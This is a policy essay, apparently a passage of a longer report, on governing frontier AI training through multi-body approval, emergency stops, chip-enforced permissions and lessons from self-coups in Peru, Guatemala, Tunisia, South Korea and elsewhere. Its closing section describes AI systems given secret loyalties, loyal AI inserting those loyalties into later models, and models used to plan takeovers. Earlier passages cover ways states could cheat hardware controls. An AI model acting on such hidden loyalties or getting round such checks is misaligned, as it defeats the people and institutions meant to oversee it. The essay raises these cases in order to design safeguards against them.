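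The tie-breaker's vote matters only when the others are evenly divided, so that is when people will try to influence it. Giving this vote to the president would be a serious mistake. The president would then control both it and the agency's vote, and would need only one of the other three bodies to approve an ally's dangerous run. There would be a 27.1% chance that at least one of them did so by mistake. A retired judge chosen by lot for each case would be harder to capture in advance.

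The approving bodies could help avoid overload by giving routine runs a standing approval, like the class approvals suggested earlier for Congress. If there were 60 runs a year above 10^26 FLOP and standing approval covered three quarters of them, 15 would still need individual decisions, or little more than one a month. The FEC's staff has kept similar routine work going while the commission lacked a quorum, publishing campaign finance reports and flagging excessive contributions.

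If one approval covers a whole class of training runs, a mistake in it applies to every run in the class. Developers would also design runs to fit the class's description, and a safe class could become dangerous as training methods improved. The approving bodies should therefore set a time limit on the approval and have the auditor inspect a random sample of the runs.

### Permissions that expire

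Expiry can itself cause deadlock, a problem Aarne and Petrie analyze for FlexHEG chips. If the approver states can't all agree on new rules before the old ones expire, every chip locks. Any one state could therefore threaten to withhold its agreement to extract concessions. This threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because its refusal to sign would disable only other states' chips.

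Their remedy is to let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules while talks continue. But if one signature is enough to extend them, a state can cheat. If new evidence of danger led all the approvers to sign stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old rules as well and keep using them in some of its data centers, where the chips could not detect that stricter rules existed.

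Requiring a majority makes this harder but brings back some of the hostage problem. If two of three approvers must agree, any two can refuse an extension until the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they are running, although an owner could claim that some chips were lost in transit. The approvers' signing devices could also number every signature, to prevent the approvers from signing two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this numbering to further research.

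In a domestic scheme, extension would be most useful for runs that had already started. A run might need three of four approvals to begin, but only two to continue for another ten days within its original FLOP limit. A vacancy would then be less likely to stop a run partway through, in the way that a lapsed UN mandate ended Ireland's part in a naval mission. However, two allied bodies could abuse this rule to keep a run going after the other two had found it dangerous. To prevent this, the lower threshold should apply only if the missing bodies are silent, not if either has voted to stop. Every extension should also go on a public register.

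The third FlexHEG remedy is a *baseline ruleset*, a set of permissions that remains when everything else expires. Under it, a chip that could confirm it was part of a small cluster with slow connections to the outside would still run anything its owner wanted. Approvers could also permanently allow particular uses, such as running a finished model they had confirmed was safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights, but warn that it would be very difficult to build into early versions of the chips.

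People could abuse a baseline in at least two ways. A developer could use distributed training to spread a large run over many small clusters. A captured majority could also put a dangerous model on the permanent list, where no later vote could remove it.

The baseline would also affect how much pressure the branches face to end a deadlock. If expiry shut down hospitals and banks, every branch would be under pressure to agree within hours. If it stopped only frontier training, a legislature that opposed such training could let the rules lapse and not renew them, with little political backlash.

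### Whether deadlock is a failure

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word *vetocracy* for a government in which so many groups can block decisions that it can hardly act. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argued that the United States had gone far in this direction, partly because courts and Congress had taken over work that other rich democracies leave to administrators. In his account, Americans distrust their agencies and add more checks, which make the agencies perform worse and create more distrust. Requiring a court, a legislature and an auditor to approve frontier AI training that an agency could license by itself is close to the pattern he criticized.

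Competition between countries strengthens the objection, because a deadlock in Washington stops only American training runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a slower pace but said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. They add that a company that pauses while others continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A country that pauses alone could face the same result.

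The opposite view is that deadlock is the right outcome when people who would bear the risk haven't agreed to it. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each approver's power to halt AI development is a benefit, because the consequences could be global and even threaten human survival. They think the veto would be most practical if it covered only chips used for research and development, while chips running existing models kept working under a baseline. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite rocket launches as a precedent, since the launch director asks every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

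The rocket analogy is weaker than it looks, because everyone in the control room wants the launch to succeed and each station reports on its own equipment. Members of Congress may want a rival party's project to fail, or may want something for their district. The analogy would fit better if each approving body could refuse only for reasons within its own area of responsibility, as the auditor could refuse only over the size of a training run.

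A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to matter much to a country many months ahead of its rivals, but repeated delays could use up that lead. Rivals can sometimes restrain each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Amodei thinks comparable global agreements on AI are unlikely, and a country designing a domestic scheme can't rely on one.

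Both sides could accept more of each other's case if they separated the causes of deadlock. Fukuyama's criticism is very strong when a training run is delayed by an empty seat or a shortage of engineers, since nobody has judged the run dangerous. It is much weaker when two institutions have read the evidence and concluded that the risk is too high, because the scheme is meant to stop such runs. The law should require each body to publish whether it has refused, is still reviewing or can't act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Approving bodies could publish their own checking times, which would reveal an overloaded office before its delays in effect banned training. A refusal based on evidence should stand, but the developer should be able to apply again as soon as it has new test results or a safer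 plan.

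## Handling emergencies

A 45-day review would be too slow if a half-trained model began breaking into other computers in its data center, or if a spy were copying it. Approval laws often include an *emergency bypass*, a procedure that lets fewer bodies than usual act when time is short. An AI scheme needs different emergency rules for stopping and starting a training run, because wrongly stopping a run is much easier to undo than wrongly starting one.

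### Why stopping a run is safer than starting one

Suppose that on day 12 of a 30-day run, the agency receives a report that the developer may have falsified its safety tests, and orders a three-day stop. The developer saves a checkpoint and the chips go idle. If the report was wrong, the developer resumes from the checkpoint. On the $40 billion cluster in the earlier example, three idle days would cost about $80 million, or a tenth of the cluster's cost for the whole run.

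Letting any one body order a stop makes timely action more likely. If each of four bodies independently had an even chance of noticing a danger, at least one would notice it 94% of the time. False alarms would also increase. If each body wrongly stopped 10% of good runs for three days, the average good run would lose 1.2 days. With 45-day stops it would lose 18 days, so a single body should be able to order only a short stop.

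In the United States, probably only the agency and the court could hold the power to order an emergency stop to training. *Chadha* rules out a stop ordered by a committee or a single chamber of Congress, and *Bowsher* probably rules out a binding order from an auditor whom Congress can remove. A committee, chamber or auditor would have to take its evidence to the agency or a judge.

An emergency start is much more dangerous. If the agency could license a run alone during a declared emergency, a president could declare one to train any model, and would still have the model when the emergency ended. Requiring the court's agreement helps, but it is a weaker safeguard than the ordinary rule that three of four bodies must agree. If each of the other bodies independently approves 10% of dangerous runs by mistake, a captured agency gets 2.8% of dangerous runs approved under the ordinary rule and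 10% when it needs only the court.

### When a stop is a weapon

A government could also use a stop to hurt a rival, by timing it to delay a launch or by ordering one after another until the developer gave up. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge the motive. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the department apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries might get around restrictions on using Anthropic's models to find software flaws. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models, though the administration's allies deny any connection to the order.

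A warning from another company may be sound, since people who build similar models are well placed to spot a flaw. The larger problem was the lack of a legal test. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when, or by what standard, to use it.

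A stop order should state its evidence and whether a competitor's tip prompted it. The developer should be able to challenge the order before a judge on the first day. No body should be able to stop the same training run twice on the same facts. If a judge finds that the order had no reasonable basis, the government could also have to pay for the idle chips. Requiring compensation for every mistaken stop would go too far, because officials might then hesitate when the danger is real.

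The law also has to say who can extend a stop. Under a three-of-four rule, two refusals block a new application, so two bodies should also be able to keep a run stopped. After the first three days, the run would resume unless a second body agreed to extend the stop.

### The case for a fast start

The best argument for an emergency start is a foreign threat. Intelligence officers might learn that a hostile country will soon have a model able to disable power grids, and that a new American model could find and repair the grids' weaknesses first. With a 45-day review and a 30-day training run, the American model would be ready after 75 days.

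But most of that delay comes from the slow review, not the number of approvals. If every body had to decide within ten days, the model would be ready after 40 days. If the agency and the court could start the run after three days without the other approvals, it would be ready after 33 days, only a week sooner. A legislature might not be able to decide within ten days, but the other three bodies could approve the run without it, or the legislature could approve a class of defensive runs in advance.

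A week could still matter in a close race, so an absolute ban on emergency starts is hard to defend. But an applicant should have to name the foreign program, explain why existing models can't do the job, and show that a ten-day review would come too late. A judge can test those claims more easily than a general statement that the country is in danger.

The body that declares an emergency shouldn't be the one that benefits from it. An emergency order to start training may give the executive the model it wants, while an order to stop training may benefit a competitor or the government's own AI project. A judge should therefore decide whether an emergency justifies starting, and any stop order should disclose who would gain from it.

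### How American emergencies become permanent

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a president's emergency by concurrent resolution. Since *Chadha*, Congress has had to pass a law instead, as with arms sales, and that takes two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes it. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 such resolutions up to February 2025. Only one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

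An emergency under the National Emergencies Act expires after a year, but the president can renew it alone. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. About half were still in force, including one over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, though the exact count depends on how one treats a few that presidents neither renewed nor formally ended.

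Congress has also weakened its own deadlines. The act gives Congress a limited number of days to vote on a resolution to end an emergency. The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* describes how the House adopted rules in 2025 under which the days in certain periods "shall not constitute a calendar day" for this purpose. Because those days were not counted, the deadline never arrived.

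*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, although they do strike down actions that go beyond the powers Congress granted. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds in February 2026. But nearly 100 emergency provisions require only a declaration of emergency, which leaves judges little to review. Diamond also found that Trump, in the first year of his second term, issued about as many emergency orders outside the main economic sanctions law as any earlier president this century had issued in four or eight years.

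An approval law can avoid these weaknesses because most of the president's emergency powers come from Congress rather than the Constitution, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Congress could make an emergency license expire unless other bodies approve it, so ending it would not require overriding a veto. H.R. 3908, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would similarly end each national emergency after 20 days of congressional business unless a joint resolution approves it. Twenty such days can take well over a month, long enough to finish a large training run, so a limit for AI should count hours or calendar days.

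### Acting first and asking later

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance without a court order, but must tell a judge of the special surveillance court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance ends and the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence. The deadline was 24 hours in the 1978 law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress extended it to 72 hours, and in 2008 to seven days. An AI agency would probably ask for similar extensions.

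Seven days would be a tolerable limit for an emergency start, because a 30-day training run would be less than a quarter complete by then. Britain is stricter with urgent warrants, which must be reviewed within three days.

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 normally requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to approve armed deployments abroad in advance. The government may act first if any delay would be dangerous, or if a public debate would endanger people whom the troops are trying to rescue. It must keep the Bundestag informed and request approval without delay, and if the Bundestag refuses, the deployment must end.

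In a 2011 rescue, German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Libya, and the government never asked the Bundestag for approval. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that it hadn't needed to, because the mission was over before the Bundestag could have voted. The government only had to inform parliament promptly and fully. This is reasonable for a rescue, since a later vote couldn't have changed anything. But if the same rule applied to AI training, a developer could avoid ratification by finishing a run quickly. People can use the resulting model for years, so the law should still require approval before anyone uses it.

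### Making each extension harder to get

Emergency powers can fail even at their stated purpose. About nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the provisions gave the executive greater advantages, especially where it was easier to declare an emergency.

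Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this result. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The comparison can't fully rule out that countries with weak disaster services also tend to have powerful executives, and an AI training run is very different from an earthquake. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a broader bypass would make a country safer. A leader attempting a self-coup would also have a strong reason to claim an emergency.

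In a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone for only a week or two, while the legislature met to consider the emergency. A simple majority could then extend the emergency powers for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman took the idea partly from South Africa, where the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

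Because the threshold rises, a president's own party can't keep an emergency going for long. Even a 60% vote would usually need support from both parties, because one party rarely holds 60 of the Senate's 100 seats. But a minority of just over a fifth could eventually end emergency measures while the danger continued. Congress could also repeal the thresholds by ordinary law.

Ackerman's two-month steps are longer than a whole training run, and no legislature will vote on a run every few days. An AI scheme could instead require more bodies to approve each extension. One body could stop a run for three days, but two would have to agree to extend the stop. Starting a run could require two bodies' approval, and continuing it could require three.

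### What two American bills would allow

In July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let officials halt AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the intelligence director | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
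| Trigger | A listed incident has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What it covers | Mainly systems in use | Development, release and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time without limit |
| Court review | Appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims |
| Role of Congress | Receives a report, with no deadline | Committees receive notice within three days |

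The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident, so officials couldn't use it on a prediction alone. But the list of incidents is broad and includes an AI system pursuing an unintended goal outside testing, even if no one is hurt. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Brennan Center reported in June that the agency had lost a third of its staff and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, so its technical judgment might be poor. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure. A stop key raises a similar worry because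 it could be stolen, which is another reason for stops to expire within days.

The FRONTIER Act would cover training itself and is more carefully drafted. An order would have to state its reasons and the conditions that would end it, and the secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. The act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had trouble using export controls for that purpose.

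The weak point of the emergency procedure is the provisional order. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue one, and no court can review it on ordinary grounds until a final order replaces it. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never hear an ordinary challenge. Forty-five idle days on the example cluster would cost about $1.2 billion, enough to seriously damage a smaller developer. A final order and three renewals could then extend the halt beyond a year.

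Both bills leave the decision to a Cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, and Congress gets information but no vote. Neither bill needs an emergency procedure for starting training, because neither requires permission to train.

### A model trained under an approval that later fails

Suppose the agency and the court start an emergency training run, and the other bodies refuse to approve it ten days later. Review after the fact is less effective here than for a wiretap. Officers can't forget a conversation they overheard, but they often need it as evidence, and a judge can exclude it from a trial. A model is useful without a judge's permission. Its owner can copy it, use it to find software flaws, or train a smaller model on its answers, and deleting the original undoes none of this.

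Limiting the computation allowed under the first license reduces what anyone can gain from it. But if the license covered a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, the developer could still use 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP before the other bodies decided, which is slightly more than GPT-4's entire training run. That would also be more than enough to add a dangerous skill to an existing model, because fine-tuning takes little computation.

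The better protection is to separate training from use. The developer could train the model while the other bodies reviewed the application, but until they approved it, the model would stay sealed and only the auditor could test it. This would keep most of the time saved by the early start. Chips that encrypt the model could eventually enforce the seal. Until such chips exist, the seal would depend on inspectors in the data center, who would probably miss a determined insider.

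If approval fails, the developer should delete the model and anything trained on its outputs. The FRONTIER Act would by default extend a halt to models trained substantially on a restricted model's outputs, but only if the developer made those models after receiving the order. An AI approval scheme should also cover models made earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires companies to preserve a halted model's weights, which investigators may need. A court could keep one sealed copy for investigators and order the deletion of all others.

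### Sample clauses

These clauses assume a three-of-four rule and would need adapting to each country's constitution.

**Emergency stop.** "The agency or a judge of the approving court may suspend a training run for up to 72 hours after finding in writing that continuing it creates an imminent danger of serious harm. The order must state the evidence and identify any competitor or government project known to benefit from the suspension. The developer must save the model and may immediately ask a judge who did not issue the order to lift it. A second approving body may extend the suspension once, for up to 14 days. When the suspension ends, the run may resume unless two approving bodies have withdrawn their approval. No body may suspend the same run again on the same facts."

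**Emergency start.** "The agency and the approving court may jointly license a training run before the other bodies decide, if the court finds that a specific foreign threat makes a ten-day review too slow and that no existing model is adequate. The license shall release no more than a quarter of the requested computation and expire after ten days. Neither body may renew it, alone or jointly. Until three approving bodies have approved the run, no one may use or copy the model or train another on its outputs, but the auditor may test it. If three bodies have not approved the run within ten days, the developer shall stop training, give the court one sealed copy, and delete all other copies and every model derived from them."

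## Which approving body a self-coup can neutralize most easily

A 72-hour limit on emergency orders works only if the president obeys it. In a self-coup the leader breaks the law on purpose, and the bodies that must approve a training run become targets. Political scientists have recorded dozens of self-coups since 1945, which provide decent evidence about how leaders deal with legislatures and courts, but much less about how they deal with agencies and auditors.

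### What the datasets count

John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped compile the Colpus dataset of coups, summarized its figures on self-coups in Asia Times in December 2024. They define a self-coup as a sitting leader taking or sponsoring illegal action against others in the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain power. They leave out power grabs that follow constitutional procedure, such as the 2017 court ruling that freed Evo Morales from term limits in Bolivia.

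By this definition, democratically elected leaders have attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, about a third of them in the last decade. Over half targeted the legislature or the judiciary, and around 40% tried to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration. More than four in five of the 46 self-coups succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups.

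Other researchers get different totals because they define "self-coup" differently. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 doubtful cases. Zhu Qi's University of Essex thesis counts only leaders who tried to stay beyond their original term, and finds 83 between 1945 and 2023. That definition is too narrow for an AI approval scheme, because a president could use an illegally trained model to crush opponents in the first year of a lawful term.

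The definition in *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, fits better. It covers a chief executive who uses illegal or extra-legal means to take extraordinary powers, seize the powers of other branches, or "render powerless" a legislature or judiciary. The center classifies the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. Chin and Wright also include President Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election. The center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events up to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt, but its headline figures don't count auto-coups separately.

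The success rate is alarming but easy to misread, because leaders mostly attempt a self-coup when they expect to win. The figures also leave out any attempts that a safeguard deterred. Fewer than one in five of the 46 attempts failed, which is nine at most. That is far too few to work out statistically which institution made the difference, so the individual cases are more informative.

### Closed parliaments and judges who kept ruling

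On April 5, 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree, with soldiers around the Congress building. In his television address that night, he also announced a restructuring of the comptroller general's office, the national auditor. Within weeks he had dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges. He did not need to move against the ministries, because they already answered to him.

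Fujimori closed Congress in one night but needed more than seven months to get one that would vote his way. Under foreign pressure, he held elections in November 1992, and his supporters won a majority. The 1993 constitution let him seek a second term, and Zhu Qi writes that his allies in a later Congress passed a law of "authentic interpretation" so he could run again in 2000. When three judges of the new Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1997 that the law didn't apply to him, Congress removed them.

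President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala attempted a self-coup on May 25, 1993, announcing that he was dissolving Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court's judges met anyway and declared his decree void within a day. The electoral tribunal refused to organize the election he wanted. Business groups, unions and foreign governments opposed him. The army went along at first but then decided to enforce the court's ruling, and Serrano was out of office about a week after his announcement.

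A court is physically hard to silence because a few judges can meet in a private house and publish a ruling. But when Guatemala's Constitutional Court ruled against President Serrano's self-coup in 1993, it still needed the army to enforce the ruling. If the army had stayed with Serrano, the ruling would probably have had little effect.

In Tunisia, President Kais Saied suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister on July 25, 2021, and military vehicles blocked the parliament's entrance. According to the Belfer Center's *Why militaries support presidential coups*, he had courted the long-neglected armed forces beforehand. He made a military doctor health minister, put the military in charge of the COVID-19 response and promoted its top officers. The article argues that powerful, politicized militaries tend to mount their own coups, while weaker, apolitical ones tend to assist a president's.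 An apolitical army is therefore a weaker safeguard against a self-coup than it might seem.

An approving body with empty seats is the easiest to neutralize, because a leader doesn't have to do anything to it. Tunisia's 2014 constitution provided for a constitutional court, but parliament had never agreed on its members, so no court existed to rule on President Saied's actions in 2021. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that protected judges' independence, and in June he dismissed 57 judges.

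In March 2022, more than half of Tunisia's suspended lawmakers met online and voted to cancel Saied's decrees. He dissolved parliament the same day, and no one with the power to enforce the vote did so. Still, the vote shows that a legislature can reach a decision after soldiers have taken its building. If chips checked for the legislature's signature, an online vote could have a direct effect, provided the clerks had kept the signing key outside the building.

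Peru's President Pedro Castillo had prepared much less when he announced the dissolution of Congress on December 7, 2022, hours before it was due to vote on removing him. His ministers resigned, and the army and police declined to help. Congress met as planned and removed him by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him that afternoon. Fujimori had given much the same order thirty years earlier, but with the army's support.

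### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The military decree banned the National Assembly's activities, and the research institute GIGA (2025) describes elite units moving to occupy key institutions. Just after 1 a.m., the Assembly voted to demand the repeal of martial law, and at about 4:30 Yoon said on television that he would lift it, according to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*.

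The National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 of the 108 members of Yoon's own party in favor. The constitution requires a majority of all 300 members, or 151. If soldiers and police had kept out 40 more lawmakers, even a unanimous vote would have failed. Some members climbed over the fence to get in. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had livestreamed an appeal for citizens to come to the Assembly. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives much of the credit to the passivity of the troops and police, who never made a clear and coordinated effort.

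A legislature that must gather hundreds of members in one room to vote is easy to disable during a self-coup. The approval rules for AI training could let members vote remotely during an attack, but this would require safeguards against forged votes and votes cast under threat.

The Constitutional Court was nearly unable to act. When the Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, three of the court's nine seats were empty, and removing a president takes six votes, so any one of the six judges could have kept him in office. An acting president filled two seats at the end of the month. In April 2025 the eight judges removed Yoon unanimously. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that the court found his decree lacked legal grounds and hadn't followed the required procedures.

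Those procedures included a form of concurrence, since Yoon had to let his Cabinet deliberate first. According to Kim, Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the declaration, and several later testified that he had only told them his decision. He failed to summon nine others, or told them too late. Afterwards he falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse and then destroyed it. A paper approval can quite easily be falsified after the fact like this. A digital signature proves who signed but not when, so the approving bodies should also publish each signed approval immediately in a register that several of them keep separately.

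The courts have punished Yoon severely, though his main case is still under appeal. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Yoon says the decree was a legitimate use of presidential authority. Prosecutors sought the death penalty on appeal, and the verdict is due on January 26, 2027. His seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest and related offenses became final in July 2026.

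In a third case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). A president who can manufacture a foreign threat can also cite it in an application for an emergency training run. The judge who hears such an application should see the underlying intelligence and ask what the government did to cause the threat.

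### Capture without soldiers

In February 2020, Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, walked into the Legislative Assembly with armed soldiers to press members to approve a security loan, but they didn't. A year later his party won a large majority. On May 1, 2021, the new Assembly's first day, it dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, and installed replacements that night. In September the new judges ruled that the president could run for immediate re-election, which earlier rulings had forbidden.

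Bringing soldiers into the legislative chamber gained Bukele nothing. He later won control of the legislature through an election, used it to gain control of the court, and got a second term through the court. Datasets that count only illegal seizures of power don't handle this kind of sequence well, because many of the steps look lawful.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It changed the rules so that it could nominate constitutional judges without the opposition, and it enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. By 2013 it had chosen most of them. Parliament also gave a former Fidesz legislator a 12-year term as head of the State Audit Office. All of this followed formal procedure, so if the law had required the audit office to certify AI training runs, its head would have had the legal authority to do so.

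Poland's Law and Justice party had no such majority when it took power in 2015. It named three judges to Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled, and the government refused to publish some of the tribunal's rulings, which kept them from taking legal effect. Within about two years, the party's appointees were a majority. The party lost power in 2023, but most of its judges stayed because they had nine-year terms. Long terms make it harder for a new president to replace honest judges, but they also keep captured judges in office after voters remove the party that appointed them.

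Elections reverse some slow captures. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, examined 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought another term. The incumbents lost 30 of them, including 22 of 54 in countries that were still democracies but only 8 of 51 in autocracies. These are better odds than opponents of a sudden self-coup have had, but voters may have to wait years for an election, while a large training run takes about a month.

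### Silencing a body and obtaining its approval

If the law counts silence as refusal, closing the legislature helps a leader block training runs but doesn't help start one, because a closed legislature can't sign an approval. Packing a court can help start one, because the court can still sign and a chip that verifies the signature can't detect whether the leader controls the judge.

This difference matters especially in the United States, where a president can stop a rival's training run by vetoing the statute that approves it, without closing Congress. Closing Congress wouldn't help a president start an ally's run either, if the scheme treats silence as refusal. Such a scheme therefore adds little reason to close Congress by force, but it does add a reason to appoint compliant judges and to punish party members who vote against the president's wishes.

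The one way to get approval from a closed legislature is to seize its clerks' signing devices. If both halves of the legislature's key are in the same building, soldiers who take over the parliament may find them and could supply its signature within the hour. The halves should be kept in different cities, and either clerk should be able to erase one remotely.

Ignoring a court also achieves less when chips enforce its decisions than when officials do. When the Polish government refused to publish court rulings, it exploited the court's reliance on a government printer. A court that signs licenses with its own cryptographic key doesn't need the executive to publish its decisions. Defiance still works if enforcement depends on inspectors and data-center operators, or if the president controls the chips' firmware.

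### Ranking the four bodies

The agency is the easiest body to neutralize. A president who can fire its head can appoint an acting replacement and get the approval signed the same day. Doing this doesn't require a self-coup, and the datasets don't record it as one.

An auditor inside the executive branch is almost as easy to neutralize. US federal departments have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who investigate waste and abuse. On the night of January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them by email, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. In September, eight months after the firings, a federal judge ruled that they were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and fire them again.

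The president can't fire the head of the Government Accountability Office, because only Congress can remove that official. But budget cuts can also weaken an auditor. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the office's funding by about half, though Congress didn't adopt the cut. An auditor with half its inspectors would take twice as long to check a data center, or check half as much, without necessarily refusing anything.

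| Body | Main methods | Time to silence it | Time to obtain its approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Dismissal, loyal appointments | A day | A day |
| Auditor in the executive branch | Dismissal, budget cuts | A day | Days, with an acting head |
| Court | Packing, dismissal of judges, defiance | Days, though judges may keep ruling | A night with a loyal supermajority, otherwise years |
| Legislature | Closure, arrests, party loyalty | Hours with troops | None if its majority is loyal, otherwise until an election |

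A president facing a hostile legislature would usually get approval most easily from the agency, then the auditor, then the court, and finally the legislature. The order for silencing them is the same, except that the legislature is easier to silence than the court. Troops closed the legislatures in Lima and Tunis within hours, while Guatemala's judges kept ruling after Serrano abolished their court.

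Party loyalty can reverse the order. If the president's party has a disciplined majority, the legislature will approve an ally's training run without coercion, and may be more willing to do so than career officials at the agency. It can then help the executive take control of the other bodies, as the assemblies in El Salvador and Hungary did. Control of a court doesn't usually give a president control of the legislature, so the legislature deserves the most protection, even where it isn't the easiest to capture.

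The ranking of an auditor who answers to the legislature also depends on which party controls the legislature. The auditor is hard for a president to neutralize while the opposition has control, but easy once the president's party does. Such an auditor therefore adds little independence under a legislature controlled by the president's party, when it would be most useful.

The ranks of the agency and the auditor are the least certain. The Colpus figures group targets into legislatures and courts, elections, other elites and nominal executives, so they give no rate for attacks on regulators or auditors. The evidence on auditors is limited to Fujimori's restructuring, Hungary's appointment and the American firings, and the last two weren't self-coups. The order of courts and legislatures has more support, but most of it comes from Latin America, where presidents and congresses have often fought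 for control.

### If AI replaces the people who refuse

Chin and Wright find that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites defect, sometimes when crowds in the streets make soldiers nervous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

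The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly demand AI systems that put presidential orders above the law. Someone who controlled an AI project could give its systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appeared to serve the public but obeyed that person when it mattered. Or a few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into military systems or find weak points in the constitution. These routes can reinforce each other, for example if an openly loyal AI workforce inserted secret loyalties into the next generation of models, with few or no humans left to notice.

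Even partial automation of a military could be dangerous. According to the paper, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening. In Seoul, a modest number of soldiers who followed orders without hesitation might have kept 40 more lawmakers out.

Many of the people who would enforce a divided veto are in a similar position to those soldiers. A guard can refuse to let an unlicensed team into a data center, an engineer can refuse to switch on chips without a valid certificate, and a court clerk can refuse to release a signature that no judge ordered. If an executive agency replaced them with AI systems that obeyed its head, the written rules would remain without the people who made them effective. This strengthens the case for checks inside the chips, which don't depend on someone's willingness to refuse. Each approving body should also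 choose and control the software that guards its own key.

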